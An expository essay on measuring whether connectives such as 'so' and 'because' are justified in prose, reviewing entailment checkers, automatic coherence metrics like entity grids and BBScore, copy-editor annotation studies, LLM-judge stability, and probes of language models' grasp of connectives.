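If the premise raises the conclusion's probability from 0.01 to 0.08, the score is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.1. A pair of sentences can score well even if the argument leaves out some premises, but it may also score well just because both sentences are on the same topic. For example, mentioning a bridge makes a remark about its paint more probable, whether or not the "so" between them is justified.

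The combined method did well on errors that researchers had planted in deductive arguments, with correlations of 0.89 for invented facts and 0.88 for added negations. Its correlation with human ratings of the overall quality of models' own reasoning was only 0.36 for math word problems and 0.22 for questions about a paragraph. Both of these figures improved on earlier methods, but planted errors are evidently much easier to find than real ones.

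Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues tested an NLI model more directly in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024). They collected 1,002 answers from three language models, with 3,360 reasoning steps, and had five annotators judge each one. In one task, the annotators checked facts against Wikipedia. In another, they assumed that all the stated facts were true and decided whether each logical step followed from the question and the earlier steps. A step concluding that Texas has more people than California therefore passed if the earlier steps gave Texas the larger number, even though the number was wrong.

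The NLI model was the best of six systems at deciding whether a Wikipedia paragraph supported a factual step, with a macro-F1 of 88.4 out of 100. (Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones.) It came last of five systems on the logical steps, with 47.3. A program that approved every step would have scored about 44. PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that Google released in 2023, scored 77.6.

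The NLI model marked too many steps incorrect, as one would expect if it accepted only strict entailment, while the language models marked too many correct. The human annotators also found the task hard. Their agreement on logical steps was 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and Jacovi and colleagues left 18% of the answers out of the main test because the annotators could not agree on a label for at least one step.

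Strict entailment rejects a good deal of sound human reasoning too. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, studied P-FOLIO, a collection of logic problems with human-written solutions that cite the premises for each step. A language model translated the steps into formal logic, and a program called Z3 tested whether the cited premises could all be true while the conclusion was false. A step passed if this was impossible.

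Of the 1,305 steps that reached this test, 230 failed. But 191 of those passed once Z3 had all the problem's premises, not just the cited ones. In one of these 191 steps, the writer concluded that some German politician had sat in both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The writer cited the premise that Heinrich Schmidt had belonged to both, but left out the premise that Schmidt was a German politician.

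Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 by hand and found 21 human reasoning errors, 11 bad translations and 7 mistakes in the dataset. One of the reasoning errors concerned the Harry Styles song "As It Was". The premise said the song was not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century, and the writer concluded that it was neither. Only 9% of the original flags pointed to a human reasoning error, compared with 54% of those left after the second test.

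Requiring each sentence to entail the next would also reward redundancy. "I have two cats. I have a cat" would pass, although the second sentence adds nothing. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) builds a theory in which speakers avoid redundancy and so rarely follow a sentence with one that it entails.

People are a little more redundant than that. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, looked for sentences entailed by the five before them. They kept those that two NLI models agreed on and removed mistakes by hand. The share of entailed sentences ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. About 44% of the entailed sentences were repetitions, as when a reviewer who had found a lemon in a beer added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions.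 Some of these were useful, as when a passage on the extinct animal Glaucosaurus rules out the alternatives and then concludes, "So, it is very likely to be an edaphosaur."

These shares are probably too low, because the two NLI models often disagreed. On Yahoo Answers, one labelled 1.63% of sentences as entailed and the other 8.16%. The shares also cover all sentences, and those that begin with "so" may well follow from their context more often. Still, most good sentences would fail a strict entailment test, and many of those that passed would be repeats.

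### Valid steps and coherent steps

Giving the checker more premises is an improvement, but it introduces another problem. Lee and Hockenmaier separate two properties of a reasoning step that researchers often run together. A step is valid if it follows from the earlier ones, or at least, in some looser versions, doesn't contradict them. It is coherent if the earlier steps have already supplied what it needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing has explained where the 42 came from. (This is narrower than propositional coherence.)

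Deleting a step from a sound solution can make the next step incoherent but still valid, because a reader could still derive that step from the rest of the solution. How much a writer may leave out is partly a matter of taste. The survey mentions that one group of annotators counted "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step, and another did not.

Suppose someone writes in a travel plan that a meeting starts at ten, the ferry takes forty minutes and the office is fifteen minutes' walk from the pier, and then adds, "So we need the 9:05 ferry." The "so" is valid, although the writer has skipped the arithmetic, which some readers might have liked to see.

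Now suppose the plan goes on, "The fare is four pounds, so we need the 9:05 ferry." The conclusion still follows from the earlier sentences, and a program given all of them will accept it. But the "so" is unsupported, because the fare is no reason to catch that ferry. Ansari and Liza make a related point when they treat a written solution as an account of why its conclusion follows, not just as a series of claims derivable from the problem. To catch the bad "so", a checker has to test the link between the two clauses and use the rest of the text only as background.

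### Rewriting the connective as a claim

A better method is to state the relation the connective expresses as a separate sentence and check whether that sentence is supported. In the ferry example, the sentence is "The bridge closure caused the rise in ferry traffic."

The checker begins by finding the connectives. *Where Reasoning Breaks* (2026) finds them in reasoning traces by matching the text against a list of phrases for ten types of relation, including cause, contrast and condition. It leaves out "and" and "or" because they are common and ambiguous. Matching against a list is fast and easy to reproduce, but in ordinary prose a person or a language model also has to look for participles and other constructions that express the same relations.

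Next the checker decides which relation the connective signals. This is easy for "therefore" and harder for "while" or a participle. In *On the Influence of Discourse Relations in Persuasive Texts* (Turk, Kaspar and Kosseim, 2025), four language models chose from 22 relations to label 126 examples from the PDTB's annotation manual, some of which had no connective. Averaged over ten prompts, the models' macro-F1 was between 0.23 and 0.35 out of 1. It rose to 0.74 when the researchers accepted a label only if their nine best combinations of model and prompt all agreed, but all nine agreed on only 204 of the 2,064 texts the researchers later labelled. The models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better.

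A discourse relation can be labelled correctly even if it doesn't hold. Turk and colleagues quote a claim that a hurricane hit New Orleans so hard because of "all the immoral people who live there". The correct PDTB label is Cause, because the writer asserts a causal relation.

The checker then writes out the claim. Short definitions help, such as those in *DiscoTrack* (2025), a test of how well language models follow the structure of a text. *DiscoTrack* describes concession as a situation that seems incompatible with another that still holds. Its instructions tell the model to ignore the direction of a relation, but the written claim must keep that direction. "Ferry traffic doubled, so the bridge closed" is a different claim from "The bridge closed, so ferry traffic doubled."

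| Text | Claim to test | Premise it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed, so ferry traffic doubled. | The closure caused the rise in ferry traffic. | Some people who can't use the bridge take the ferry. |
| The bridge closed, so its paint is blue. | The closure made the paint blue, or is evidence that it is blue. | Closing a bridge changes its colour, or closed bridges are usually blue. |
| The bridge is closed, but cyclists can still cross it. | A closed bridge normally keeps cyclists off. | "Closed" usually applies to everyone. |
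| Several crossings have shut. For example, the ferry has a café. | A ferry with a café is an instance of a crossing that has shut. | Ferries with cafés don't run. |

Before testing a causal claim, the checker has to remove the connective from the original text. If "The bridge closed, so ferry traffic doubled" stays in the context, an NLI model can correctly label "The closure caused the rise" as entailed, because "so" already states it. A claim that the blue paint caused the rise would pass in the same way. The checker should supply the two clauses as separate facts, along with the rest of the passage.

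Judging whether one sentence follows from its neighbour can require the surrounding passage. Sadat and Caragea took pairs of neighbouring sentences from research papers, removed linking phrases such as "Thus" and "In contrast", and asked three experts to label the relation without seeing the rest of the paper. The majority label matched the deleted phrase for 91.6% of the contrasts but only 74.6% of the pairs where one sentence had given a reason for the other. Many of the unmatched reasons probably depended on something earlier in the paper, since it is unlikely that a quarter of the inferences were unsupported.

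A checker for connectives also needs a source of background knowledge. *Entailer* (2022), a question-answering system, generates its own premises for a statement, then scores the truth of each premise separately from the inference to the statement. A checker for connectives should also score these separately, because a language model can easily generate a false premise that supports the inference. For example, "Workers paint closed bridges blue" would support the inference that a closed bridge was painted blue, but the checker should reject the premise as false.

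Finally, the checker should assume both clauses are true and judge whether the claim is reasonable given the passage and common knowledge. A reasonable claim may still be false, as this one would be if a music festival had caused the extra ferry traffic. The checker should also record the premise it relied on, so that others can dispute it, and should be allowed to answer "unclear".

Asking about one connective at a time is better than asking about a whole text. When Jacovi and colleagues had language models judge an entire chain of reasoning at once, GPT-3's macro-F1 was 35.6 and PaLM 2's was 61.9. Combining each model's judgments of the separate steps raised these scores to 71.9 and 76.4.

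The parts of this check exist separately, but no published study appears to have measured how well the full check works on ordinary prose.

### Two rates

A study that compares writers needs both C, the number of connectives per 1,000 words, including constructions that serve the same function, and U, the share of them that are unsupported. The number of unsupported connectives per 1,000 words is C × U.

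In this invented example, the two numbers favour different writers:

| | C | U | Faults per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 10 | 20% | 2.00 |
| Writer B | 18 | 12% | 2.16 |

B's connectives are more reliable than A's, but B uses so many more of them that a page of its text contains slightly more faults. U measures how far a reader can trust a given "because", and C × U measures how often readers will meet a bad one. If post-training made a model use more connectives without changing U, its text would have more faults per page.

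A writer can also reduce the fault count to zero by using no connectives. The result might be a list of unrelated remarks, so a low count does not by itself show that a text is coherent.

Telling the two writers apart takes far more text when counting faults than when measuring U. In 10,000 words from each writer, we would expect about 20 faults from A and 22 from B, a gap that could easily be due to chance. If faults occur independently, that gap reaches two standard errors only with roughly 650,000 words from each. The gap in U, between 20% and 12%, reaches two standard errors with about 14,000 words from each.

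### When the checker makes mistakes

These figures assume a perfect checker. Suppose instead that 5% of connectives are unsupported, and that a program flags 80% of the unsupported ones (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of the supported ones (its specificity). Those would be respectable figures for such a difficult task. For 1,000 connectives, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
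|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The program flags 13.5% of the connectives, nearly three times the share that are actually unsupported, and only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct. Supported connectives are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones.

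It also makes differences between writers look smaller. If another writer's true share is 10%, the program flags 17% of that writer's connectives. One writer's true share is twice the other's, but the flagged share is only about a quarter higher.

A researcher who knows the program's error rates can correct for them:

U = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.135 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.05, which is the true share. The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. With the same 13.5% flagged, a specificity of 92% would imply that 7.6% of connectives are unsupported, and a specificity of 88% would imply 2.2%.

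The error rates may also differ between writers. A program might wrongly flag more connectives in technical prose, where the missing premises are specialist knowledge, than in a chatbot's general advice. If its specificity were 85% for the technical writer and 90% for the chatbot, and both had a true U of 5%, it would flag 18.25% of the technical writer's connectives and 13.5% of the chatbot's. The technical writer's measured rate would be about a third higher despite the equal true rates. Researchers therefore have to measure the error rates separately for each kind of text they compare.

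People need to label a sample in each case, including connectives that the program passed. Reviewing only the flagged connectives would remove the 95 false alarms but would not find the 10 faults that the program missed. Finding those takes a lot of checking, because only about one in 100 of the passed connectives is faulty.

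## What automatic coherence scores measure

Researchers have long had automatic measures that give a whole text a single coherence score, which is quicker than checking each connective. If that score reliably fell whenever a connective was unsupported, it would be a good substitute for those checks.

An invented text makes it possible to try this on each kind of measure:

> The public pool has one pump. The pump is broken. Therefore, the council has closed the pool. The pool will reopen soon.

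If "The pump is broken. Therefore, the pool is closed" is changed so that the pump is "grey" instead of "broken", the conclusion no longer follows, because a pump's colour is no reason to close a pool. The nouns, the connective and the order of the sentences stay the same. A measure of propositional coherence should give the grey version a clearly worse score.

### Shared nouns

The best-known early measure is the entity grid, which Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata developed in the 2000s. It builds on Centering Theory, which holds that neighbouring sentences in a coherent text tend to stay with the same people and things, as Guz, Bateni and colleagues (2020) explain in *Neural RST-based Evaluation of Discourse Coherence*. A program makes a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each entity, and fills in the entity's grammatical role:

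| | pool | pump | council |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public pool has one pump. | subject | object | – |
| The pump is broken. | – | subject | – |
| Therefore, the council has closed the pool. | object | – | subject |
| The pool will reopen soon. | subject | – | – |

The program then goes down each column and counts each kind of step from one sentence to the next. In three of the nine steps here, an entity goes from subject to absent. A model learns from many such tables which proportions are typical of coherent text.

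The grid leaves out "broken" and "grey", because they are adjectives, as well as "therefore". The two versions have the same grid, so they must get the same score.

A later measure, which Zhao, Strube and Eger (2022) present in *DiscoScore*, compares a machine-written summary or translation with a human-written reference. It relies on BERT, an older language model that turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the words around it. One variant adds up the embeddings for every mention of a noun and measures how far the total is from the total for the same noun in the reference:

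DS-Focus = (1/N) × the sum, over shared nouns, of the distance between the two totals

Here N is the number of different nouns in the machine's text, and a lower score is better. If the sound pool text is the reference, a copy of it scores 0. The grey version scores worse because a new neighbouring word changes the embedding of "pump". The formula measures any distance from the reference, so replacing "broken" with "faulty" would also worsen the score, even though the "therefore" would still make sense.

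The other variant, DS-Sent, links sentences that share a noun and weights each link by 1 divided by the distance between the sentences, where adjacent sentences are at distance 1. In the pool example, the first two sentences share "pump", so their link has a weight of 1. The first and last share "pool", so theirs has a weight of 1/3. The second and third sentences, joined by "therefore", share no noun, so their link has a weight of 0 whether the pump is broken or grey.

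DiscoScore did well by the usual standard. When Zhao and colleagues ranked summarization systems by DS-Focus, a version of DiscoScore, the ranking correlated at 0.76 with one based on human coherence ratings, compared with 0.42 for an older measure based on shared entities. However, DS-Focus correlated even more strongly with ratings of fluency (0.79) and relevance (0.82). Systems that did well on one of these qualities tended to do well on the others, so a score can match the coherence ratings by tracking general quality. DiscoScore also had no advantage over its rivals on individual summaries. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future versions could take connectives into account.

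### Paths through a text

Other measures treat a text as a path. *BBScore* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to turn each sentence into a point in space, then compares the path through these points with a Brownian bridge, a model of random movement between two fixed ends. It assumes that a coherent text starts and ends near its main point and may move away from it slightly in between.

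For a text of T sentences, the program draws a straight line from the first point to the last and works out where on the line each sentence should fall. The penalty for sentence i depends on its distance from that place:

penalty = distance² × (T − 1) / (2 × (i − 1) × (T − i))

The program penalizes a given distance less in the middle of a text than near its ends. In a text of 21 sentences, the penalty is about five times as large for the second sentence as for the eleventh. To get the final score, the program divides each penalty by a constant estimated from texts of the same type, adds a term that depends only on this constant and the sentence's position, and averages the results. Lower scores are meant to indicate more coherent text.

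In the pool text, changing "broken" to "grey" moves only the second point. The score gets better or worse depending on whether the new point is closer to the line. The formula does not compare the second sentence with the third, so "The pump is grey" would receive the same penalty if the next sentence began with "Meanwhile", even though the remark would then be harmless.

The constant also ties the score to a type of text. Sheng and colleagues trained their system on Wikipedia articles about cities, then compared such articles with versions that language models had completed. BBScore rated the human article as more coherent in 75% to 84% of pairs, depending on the model. The human articles might have been more coherent, or only more like the Wikipedia articles in the training set. The entity grid rated the human article higher less than half the time for five of the six models, so the two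 scores evidently measure different things, although both are meant to measure coherence.

### Expected structure

News stories tend to open with the main event, and recipes tend to list preparation before cooking. Liu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Structure Measuring*, turn this into a measure called Positional Discourse Divergence (PDD). A classifier first labels the role of each sentence. For news there are eight roles, such as main event, consequence and historical event. The program cuts the text into N stretches and compares the mix of roles in each with the mix at the same place in reference texts:

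PDD = (1/N) × the sum, over stretches, of KL(reference mix, text's mix)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. With one stretch, PDD compares only the overall mix of roles, regardless of order. With as many stretches as sentences, it effectively checks whether each sentence has the role expected at its exact position.

The effect on the pool text depends on the classifier. If it labels both the broken pump and the grey pump as background, the two versions get the same PDD. If it labels the breakdown as an earlier event and the colour as background, the score changes, but only because the second sentence has a different type. A bad reason that was also an event, such as "The pump arrived in a van", could keep the original label and score.

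### Parsed relations

A measure that uses discourse relations seems more promising, since connectives signal these relations. Lin and colleagues made an early attempt in 2011, putting relations into the cells of an entity grid. Mesgar and Strube later objected that relations link sentences rather than describe entities.

Guz and colleagues use a parser, a program that works out the structure of a text, to build an RST tree for each document. They expect the parser to produce unlikely trees for incoherent text. A neural network starts at the clauses and moves up the tree, combining the clauses' words with the labels of the relations that join them. It then classifies the document's coherence as low, medium or high.

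The test texts were emails, forum posts and business reviews that people had rated for coherence. Always choosing the most common rating was right 48.1% of the time. The full network was right 53.0% of the time, and a version with the tree and relation labels but no words was right 50.5% of the time. A version with only the shape of the tree did no better than always choosing the most common rating. Adding the relations to an existing model that used the words raised its accuracy from 55.1% to 55.4%. Relation labels therefore carry some information about coherence, but not much, at least with the parsers of 2020.

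*Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (Liu and Strube, 2025) combines discourse relations with shared entities. Its program links two sentences if both mention the same thing or if a parser trained on the PDTB finds a relation between them. One version feeds the sentences and links into a neural network that lets each sentence draw only on its own entities and relations and on the other sentences. Another lists the links in a prompt to Llama 3.1, an open language model, along with the text. With both kinds of link, the program predicted human ratings better than strong earlier methods on three collections of texts.

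Measuring coherence requires both discourse relations and entity links. In one example story, a strike stops a man called John from getting to the airport. If the last sentence were "So, Maria couldn't get to the airport", the parser might find the same relation as it would if the sentence named John, but the reader would wonder who Maria was. The entity links would reveal the problem.

The grey pump is a harder case because there is nothing wrong with its entities. For the sound pool text, the list of links would include "sentence 2, result, sentence 3". The parser would very probably produce the same link for the grey version, since "therefore" signals a result regardless of the sentences' content. The unsupported connective would then count as one more link in the text. An explicit connective also weakens the idea behind the RST model, that a bad text is hard to parse, because it makes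 the text easier to parse.

Both systems also use the words in the text, so they could in principle learn that a colour doesn't cause a swimming pool to close. Llama might well detect the problem with the grey pump unaided, but the list of links in its prompt would label the relation as a result.

### The shuffle test

Human ratings are expensive, so many developers of these measures used the shuffle test to show that they worked. Barzilay and Lapata introduced the test along with the grid. A program shuffles the sentences of a real document, and the measure has to score the original better than the shuffled copy, which it would do half the time by guessing.

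The test can be made harder. Moving blocks of ten sentences keeps most neighbours together, so only the overall order is wrong. Shuffling a single window of three sentences leaves the rest of the document as it was. Sheng and colleagues ran all of these on their Wikipedia articles, with up to 20 shuffled copies of each:

| | Every sentence shuffled | Blocks of ten shuffled | One window of three shuffled |
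|---|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 85.7% | 64.7% | 53.0% |
| BBScore | 83.4% | 78.7% | 50.3% |
| BBScore with a trained classifier | 98.9% | 98.5% | 55.2% |
| Neural model by Moon and colleagues (2019) | 99.7% | 96.1% | 77.5% |

Three of the four scores perform close to chance when only one three-sentence window is reordered. Some of these errors are excusable, since one window, which gives a town's ratio of men to women and its median incomes, reads almost as well in the wrong order. Even so, reordering three sentences disrupts a text more than an unsupported connective does, because the connective leaves the sentence order unchanged.

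By 2021 the shuffle test was nearly solved. Liu and Strube cite work by Laban and colleagues in which models built on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, scored 97.88%. This result did not show that computers could judge coherence. Guz and colleagues, following earlier researchers, call shuffling a poor stand-in for realistic evaluation, and Sheng and colleagues cite a finding that success on such artificial tasks correlates little with success on practical ones. Sheng and colleagues add that BBScore still needed to be compared with human ratings.

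The pool text shows how an entity grid could get a perfect result on a shuffle test without detecting false reasons at all. The text's four sentences can be put in 23 other orders. The sound and grey versions have the same entity grid as each other in every order, including the original, so the method would get the same comparisons right and wrong on both. A shuffle test only compares a text with its own rearrangements, and the grey version may well be better than all of its rearrangements while still giving an absurd reason.

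Connectives may even make the test easier for a model that hasn't learned how they work. Six of the 24 orders begin with "Therefore, the council has closed the pool." A model can reject these because texts rarely open with "therefore", without having learned that the word should follow a reason.

PDD has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues validated it by having people choose the more coherent of two shuffled variants of the same article. PDD's agreement with these choices, corrected for chance, was 0.42 for news, 0.49 for long answers to questions and 0.66 for recipes. BERTScore, which compares a text's wording with that of a reference, did about as well, at 0.45, 0.42 and 0.63. The variants differed only in order, so these figures don't measure how well either metric judges the logic within a sentence.

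A more relevant test would keep the sentence order and change whether a connective is justified, as the pool example does. The classic measures were not designed for this, and most would fail it because of how they are built.

### What copy-editors mark as incoherent

Researchers have since begun prompting large language models for coherence ratings. Liu and Strube cite a 2023 study by Naismith and colleagues in which GPT-4's ratings were comparable to those of human annotators. A prompted model has no fixed formula that would prevent it from detecting the grey pump, so the only way to find out what its ratings measure is to compare them with careful human judgments, which are hard to get.

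Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, set out to define "slop", a popular word for low-quality AI text. They asked 19 people from fields including language technology, writing, linguistics and philosophy what the word meant to them. Eleven had met it before. The researchers sorted the answers into three themes with seven labels:

| Theme | Labels |
|---|---|
| Information utility | Density, relevance |
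| Information quality | Factuality, bias |
| Style quality | Structure, coherence, tone |

Structure covers repetition and formulaic patterns, and tone includes wordiness, unnatural phrasing and needlessly difficult words. Six of the 19 mentioned something the researchers classed as coherence.

The coherence label covers much more than unsupported connectives. The annotator guide describes it as poor sentence structure or organization, inconsistencies in an argument or story, and text that is hard to follow. Its example is a series of loosely related remarks with no connectives, including "Polar bears are mammals. Ice cream melts in warm weather." An editor could use the label for an unsupported "because", but the published counts don't separate such cases from disorganized paragraphs.

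Five professional copy-editors tried out the labels on ten news articles and ten short answers to search queries. Three of them, each with at least 15 years' experience, went on to the main study, which used articles by people and by AI models, and answers by AI models. Each editor first decided whether a text was slop, then highlighted the bad passages and labelled them. All three worked on the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could measure agreement.

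Pairs of editors agreed on which texts were slop only about as often as chance would produce (Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.11). They agreed much more on which passages were bad. Depending on the pair, between 64% and 80% of highlighted passages overlapped with the other editor's.

For the coherence label, kappa was 0.11 and Gwet's AC1 was 0.51. Both measure agreement corrected for chance, but they estimate chance agreement differently. Suppose two editors each find coherence faults in 23 of 100 texts, with only 7 texts in common. Neither finds a fault in 61 texts, so they agree on 68. Kappa would then be 0.10 and AC1 would be 0.50, close to the real figures.

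Shaib and colleagues prefer AC1 because the editors used the labels at different rates, and they treat a value above 0.5 as dependable. This is reasonable for describing overall agreement but less reassuring for counting faults. In the invented example, when one editor finds a fault in a text, the other also finds one only 30% of the time, compared with 23% for texts in general. On news articles alone, AC1 for coherence was 0.39, below that threshold.

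### What software recovers from their labels

Shaib and colleagues found no automatic measure of coherence they considered reliable enough to include. They tried to predict the editors' overall slop judgments from other features, such as word frequencies, repetition and sentence length. The most successful set of features described only grammar, such as how deeply clauses were nested. Given one slop text and one other text, predictions from these features would have identified the slop text 64% or 68% of the time, depending on the statistical method.

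They also gave the full annotation guide to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini. The models labeled between 3% and 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labeled about 34% on average. Kappa between the models and the editors ranged from −0.01 to 0.03. The editors' agreement with one another was hardly better, so a model was unlikely to match them all.

The results for highlighted passages are harder to excuse, because the editors agreed with each other more on these. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to look only for coherence faults in the news articles, it highlighted something in 82% of them, compared with 32% for the editors. Only 11% of the characters it highlighted were in passages the editors had labelled for coherence, and it found 2% of what they had marked. Part of the gap arises because the editors tended to highlight longer passages. Across all the labels, GPT-5's explanations were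 often complimentary, and the phrase "and easy to follow" appears 44 times.

A much smaller model, trained on annotated examples, did better on all the labels combined. About 32% of what it highlighted matched the editors' choices, and it found 30% of what they had marked. The editors' judgments evidently follow some pattern that a model can learn. The study's models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may detect this pattern without special training.

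### Rewording the question

An LLM judge, a language model that grades texts, should give the same grade when a question is reworded slightly without changing its meaning. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. On different items, the judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, decided whether a statement was true, chose the more relevant of two passages, or chose the better of two answers.

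Each judge answered every item under two wordings. It also answered the same wordings again, because a judge may change its mind even when the question is identical. The researchers subtracted the second kind of disagreement from the first:

cost of rewording = agreement on a repeated prompt − agreement across two wordings

For example, Anthropic's Claude Haiku gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 79.2% of the time when it was reworded, so rewording cost 20.6 percentage points. These are the averages, leaving out judges that were too inconsistent on repeated prompts:

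| Question | Possible answers | Average cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| How coherent is this summary? | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Is this statement true? | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Which answer is better? | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Which passage is more relevant? | A or B | 3.4 points |

Coherence was by far the least stable, but a five-point scale leaves more room for inconsistent ratings than a two-point one. When the coherence results were recalculated with 4 and 5 counted as high and the rest as low, the effect fell to 7.4 points, so the five-point scale accounts for about 59% of the original effect. Coherence was still less stable than factual accuracy, but by a factor of about 1.3 instead of 3. A different cutoff would have given a somewhat different figure.

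Most of the changed ratings moved by only one point, which matters little for a single summary. But it could matter a good deal when comparing two models whose average ratings differ by a fraction of a point, especially if the researchers who rated them used different prompts.

Stable scores can also be inaccurate. The best judge matched the experts' rounded average rating for 45.2% of the summaries, whereas answering "4" every time would have matched 34.8%. Exact matching is a strict standard on a five-point scale, and many of the misses may have been close.

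The study omits OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired wordings mean the same thing. If "coherent" in one prompt and "well organized" in another suggested different standards to a judge, some of the apparent instability would be a sensible response to that difference.

A yes-or-no question about a single connective would avoid the five-point scale, but Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that binary answers can hide uncertainty. If a judge becomes less confident but still answers yes, the recorded answer doesn't change.

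## Whether models can recognise a missing relation

A language model may accept "The pump is grey. Therefore, the council has closed the pool" as coherent because it does not internally distinguish a grey pump from a broken one as a reason for closing a pool. Or its internal state may differ between the two cases without affecting its answer. The same two explanations apply to a model that writes such a passage.

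If a model doesn't represent a coherence relation at all, it should do badly whether researchers ask it about the relation directly, look at the probabilities it gives to words, or examine its internal values. Telling it to check its own connectives wouldn't help. If it represents the relation but doesn't use it when writing, it should pass some of these tests and fail others, and better prompting or training might be enough to improve its writing.

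The bad sentence can't show which explanation is correct, because both predict it. The answer may also depend on the type of relation, since a model could represent causes well and contrasts badly.

### Choosing a connective

Early tests hid a connective and had a model fill the gap. *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (Pandia, Cong and Ettinger, 2021) did this with 17,476 passages from the PDTB. It tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three families of models from around 2019 that predict a missing word from the words on both sides. A model was right if it gave the original connective a higher probability than any of the 65 alternatives. The models were right 42% to 66% of the time, far above chance.

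Much of this success came from choosing "and". The best model, the larger RoBERTa, was right on 79% of the connectives that add something, such as "and" and "also", but on only 34% of those that introduce a result, such as "so". When BERT and RoBERTa chose wrongly, they often chose "and", which fits almost anywhere.

A stricter test used 30 pairs of passages from a psychology experiment. In one pair, Mr Brown needs glasses and shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. The next sentence should begin with "therefore" or "so" if he heads for the optician, and with a word like "however" if he heads for the shoe shop. Random guessing would get both versions right for about 25% of the pairs. Seven of the eight models got both right for 10% of the pairs or fewer, and the largest ALBERT model did for 30%.

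Scores near zero mean that a model usually gave the same kind of answer to both versions. The smallest ALBERT nearly always chose a contrast, so it was right on 90% of the passages that needed a contrast and 10% of those that needed a cause. Testing it only on the passages that needed a contrast would have missed this bias.

Pandia and colleagues also tested whether the models recognised that "and" can imply "and then", which is why "Jane got into bed and brushed her teeth" sounds odd. No model got both versions right in more than 20% of the pairs. The items were rather contorted, though, and the researchers did not test them on people.

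The results are consistent with these models representing the relations weakly or not at all. But the largest model had 355 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, so the scores are out of date. The paired design is still useful because it shows when a model is biased towards one answer.

### Learning from a connective

Newer models use "because" fluently, but they might rely mainly on knowledge of the subject. In *WUGNECTIVES*, Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) removed that help by using invented words. A reader who has never heard of a wug can infer from "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" that wugs are leafy vegetables. "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" implies the same thing, since otherwise the speaker would have nothing to concede.

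The researchers wrote 740 such sentences, put each into 12 differently worded prompts, and tested 17 open models with up to 14 billion weights. Guessing would score 50%. On causal connectives, 13 of the 17 models beat chance by at least five percentage points, both when the connective introduced a reason and when it introduced a result. Only one model exceeded 75% on both, a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on reasoning traces from a larger model, DeepSeek R1.

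All 17 models, including the reasoning model, performed at chance on concessive connectives such as "although" and "but". They often did worse than chance when "although" or "even though" came at the start of the sentence. This would happen if a model treated "although" as "because". Given a sentence saying that someone prefers wugs although they hate leafy vegetables, such a model would probably infer that wugs are not leafy vegetables, when the sentence implies that they are.

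Some other results suggest that the models do not firmly grasp what connectives mean. They averaged 63% with "for example" and 53% with "for instance", although the two phrases are interchangeable. They also did not perform reliably better with more common connectives.

Brubaker and colleagues then replaced the invented words with real ones, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale". Accuracy rose, especially in the larger models, and rose least for concession. But a model can say that mangos are fruits without reading the sentence, so it may answer correctly even if it understands the connective poorly. It may make more errors when the subject is unfamiliar.

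Training models to follow instructions had no detectable effect on these inferences. The reasoning model scored about six percentage points higher than its base version and eight higher than its instruction-tuned version. Some of the gain may have come from writing out its reasoning before answering, since the other models had to answer immediately.

The poor results on concession are partly excusable. "Although I love tall buildings, I prefer Austin to New York" implies only that Austin has fewer tall buildings, not that it has none. The researchers tried to avoid this problem by using properties that a thing either has or lacks, such as being an island. Studies of brain activity also suggest that people find concession harder to process than cause. Still, 17 models performed at chance, which is a poor result for words as common as "but" and "although".

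This test doesn't measure whether a model can recognise a missing relation. It rewards a model for accepting the relation a connective states, as a stranger would on hearing that Priya is in a good mood because it's raining. A model that accepted every "because" could get full marks on the causal items even if it could never detect one that joins unrelated claims.

### Supplying a connective that the writer left out

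*DiscoTrack* tested larger commercial models on relations in up to 12 languages. In one task, a model had to mark the connectives in a sentence. In another, it chose the relation between two stretches of text from 17 labels. In a third, it saw two neighbouring stretches with no connective between them and had to supply one, or answer that none was appropriate. These are the scores out of 100, averaged over the languages, when the prompt contained no worked examples:

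| Task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the explicit connectives | 48.6 | 39.6 |
| Label the relation | 28.0 | 48.0 |
| Supply a missing connective | 14.0 | 11.7 |

The test on missing connectives probably does not measure understanding alone, so GPT-5's low scores are not strong evidence that a leading model of 2025 could barely recognise unmarked relations. Without worked examples, GPT-5 scored lower than mT0-XL, a much weaker model that scored 19.9 even though it failed to mark a single explicit connective correctly. Adding examples raised GPT-5's score to 23.3.

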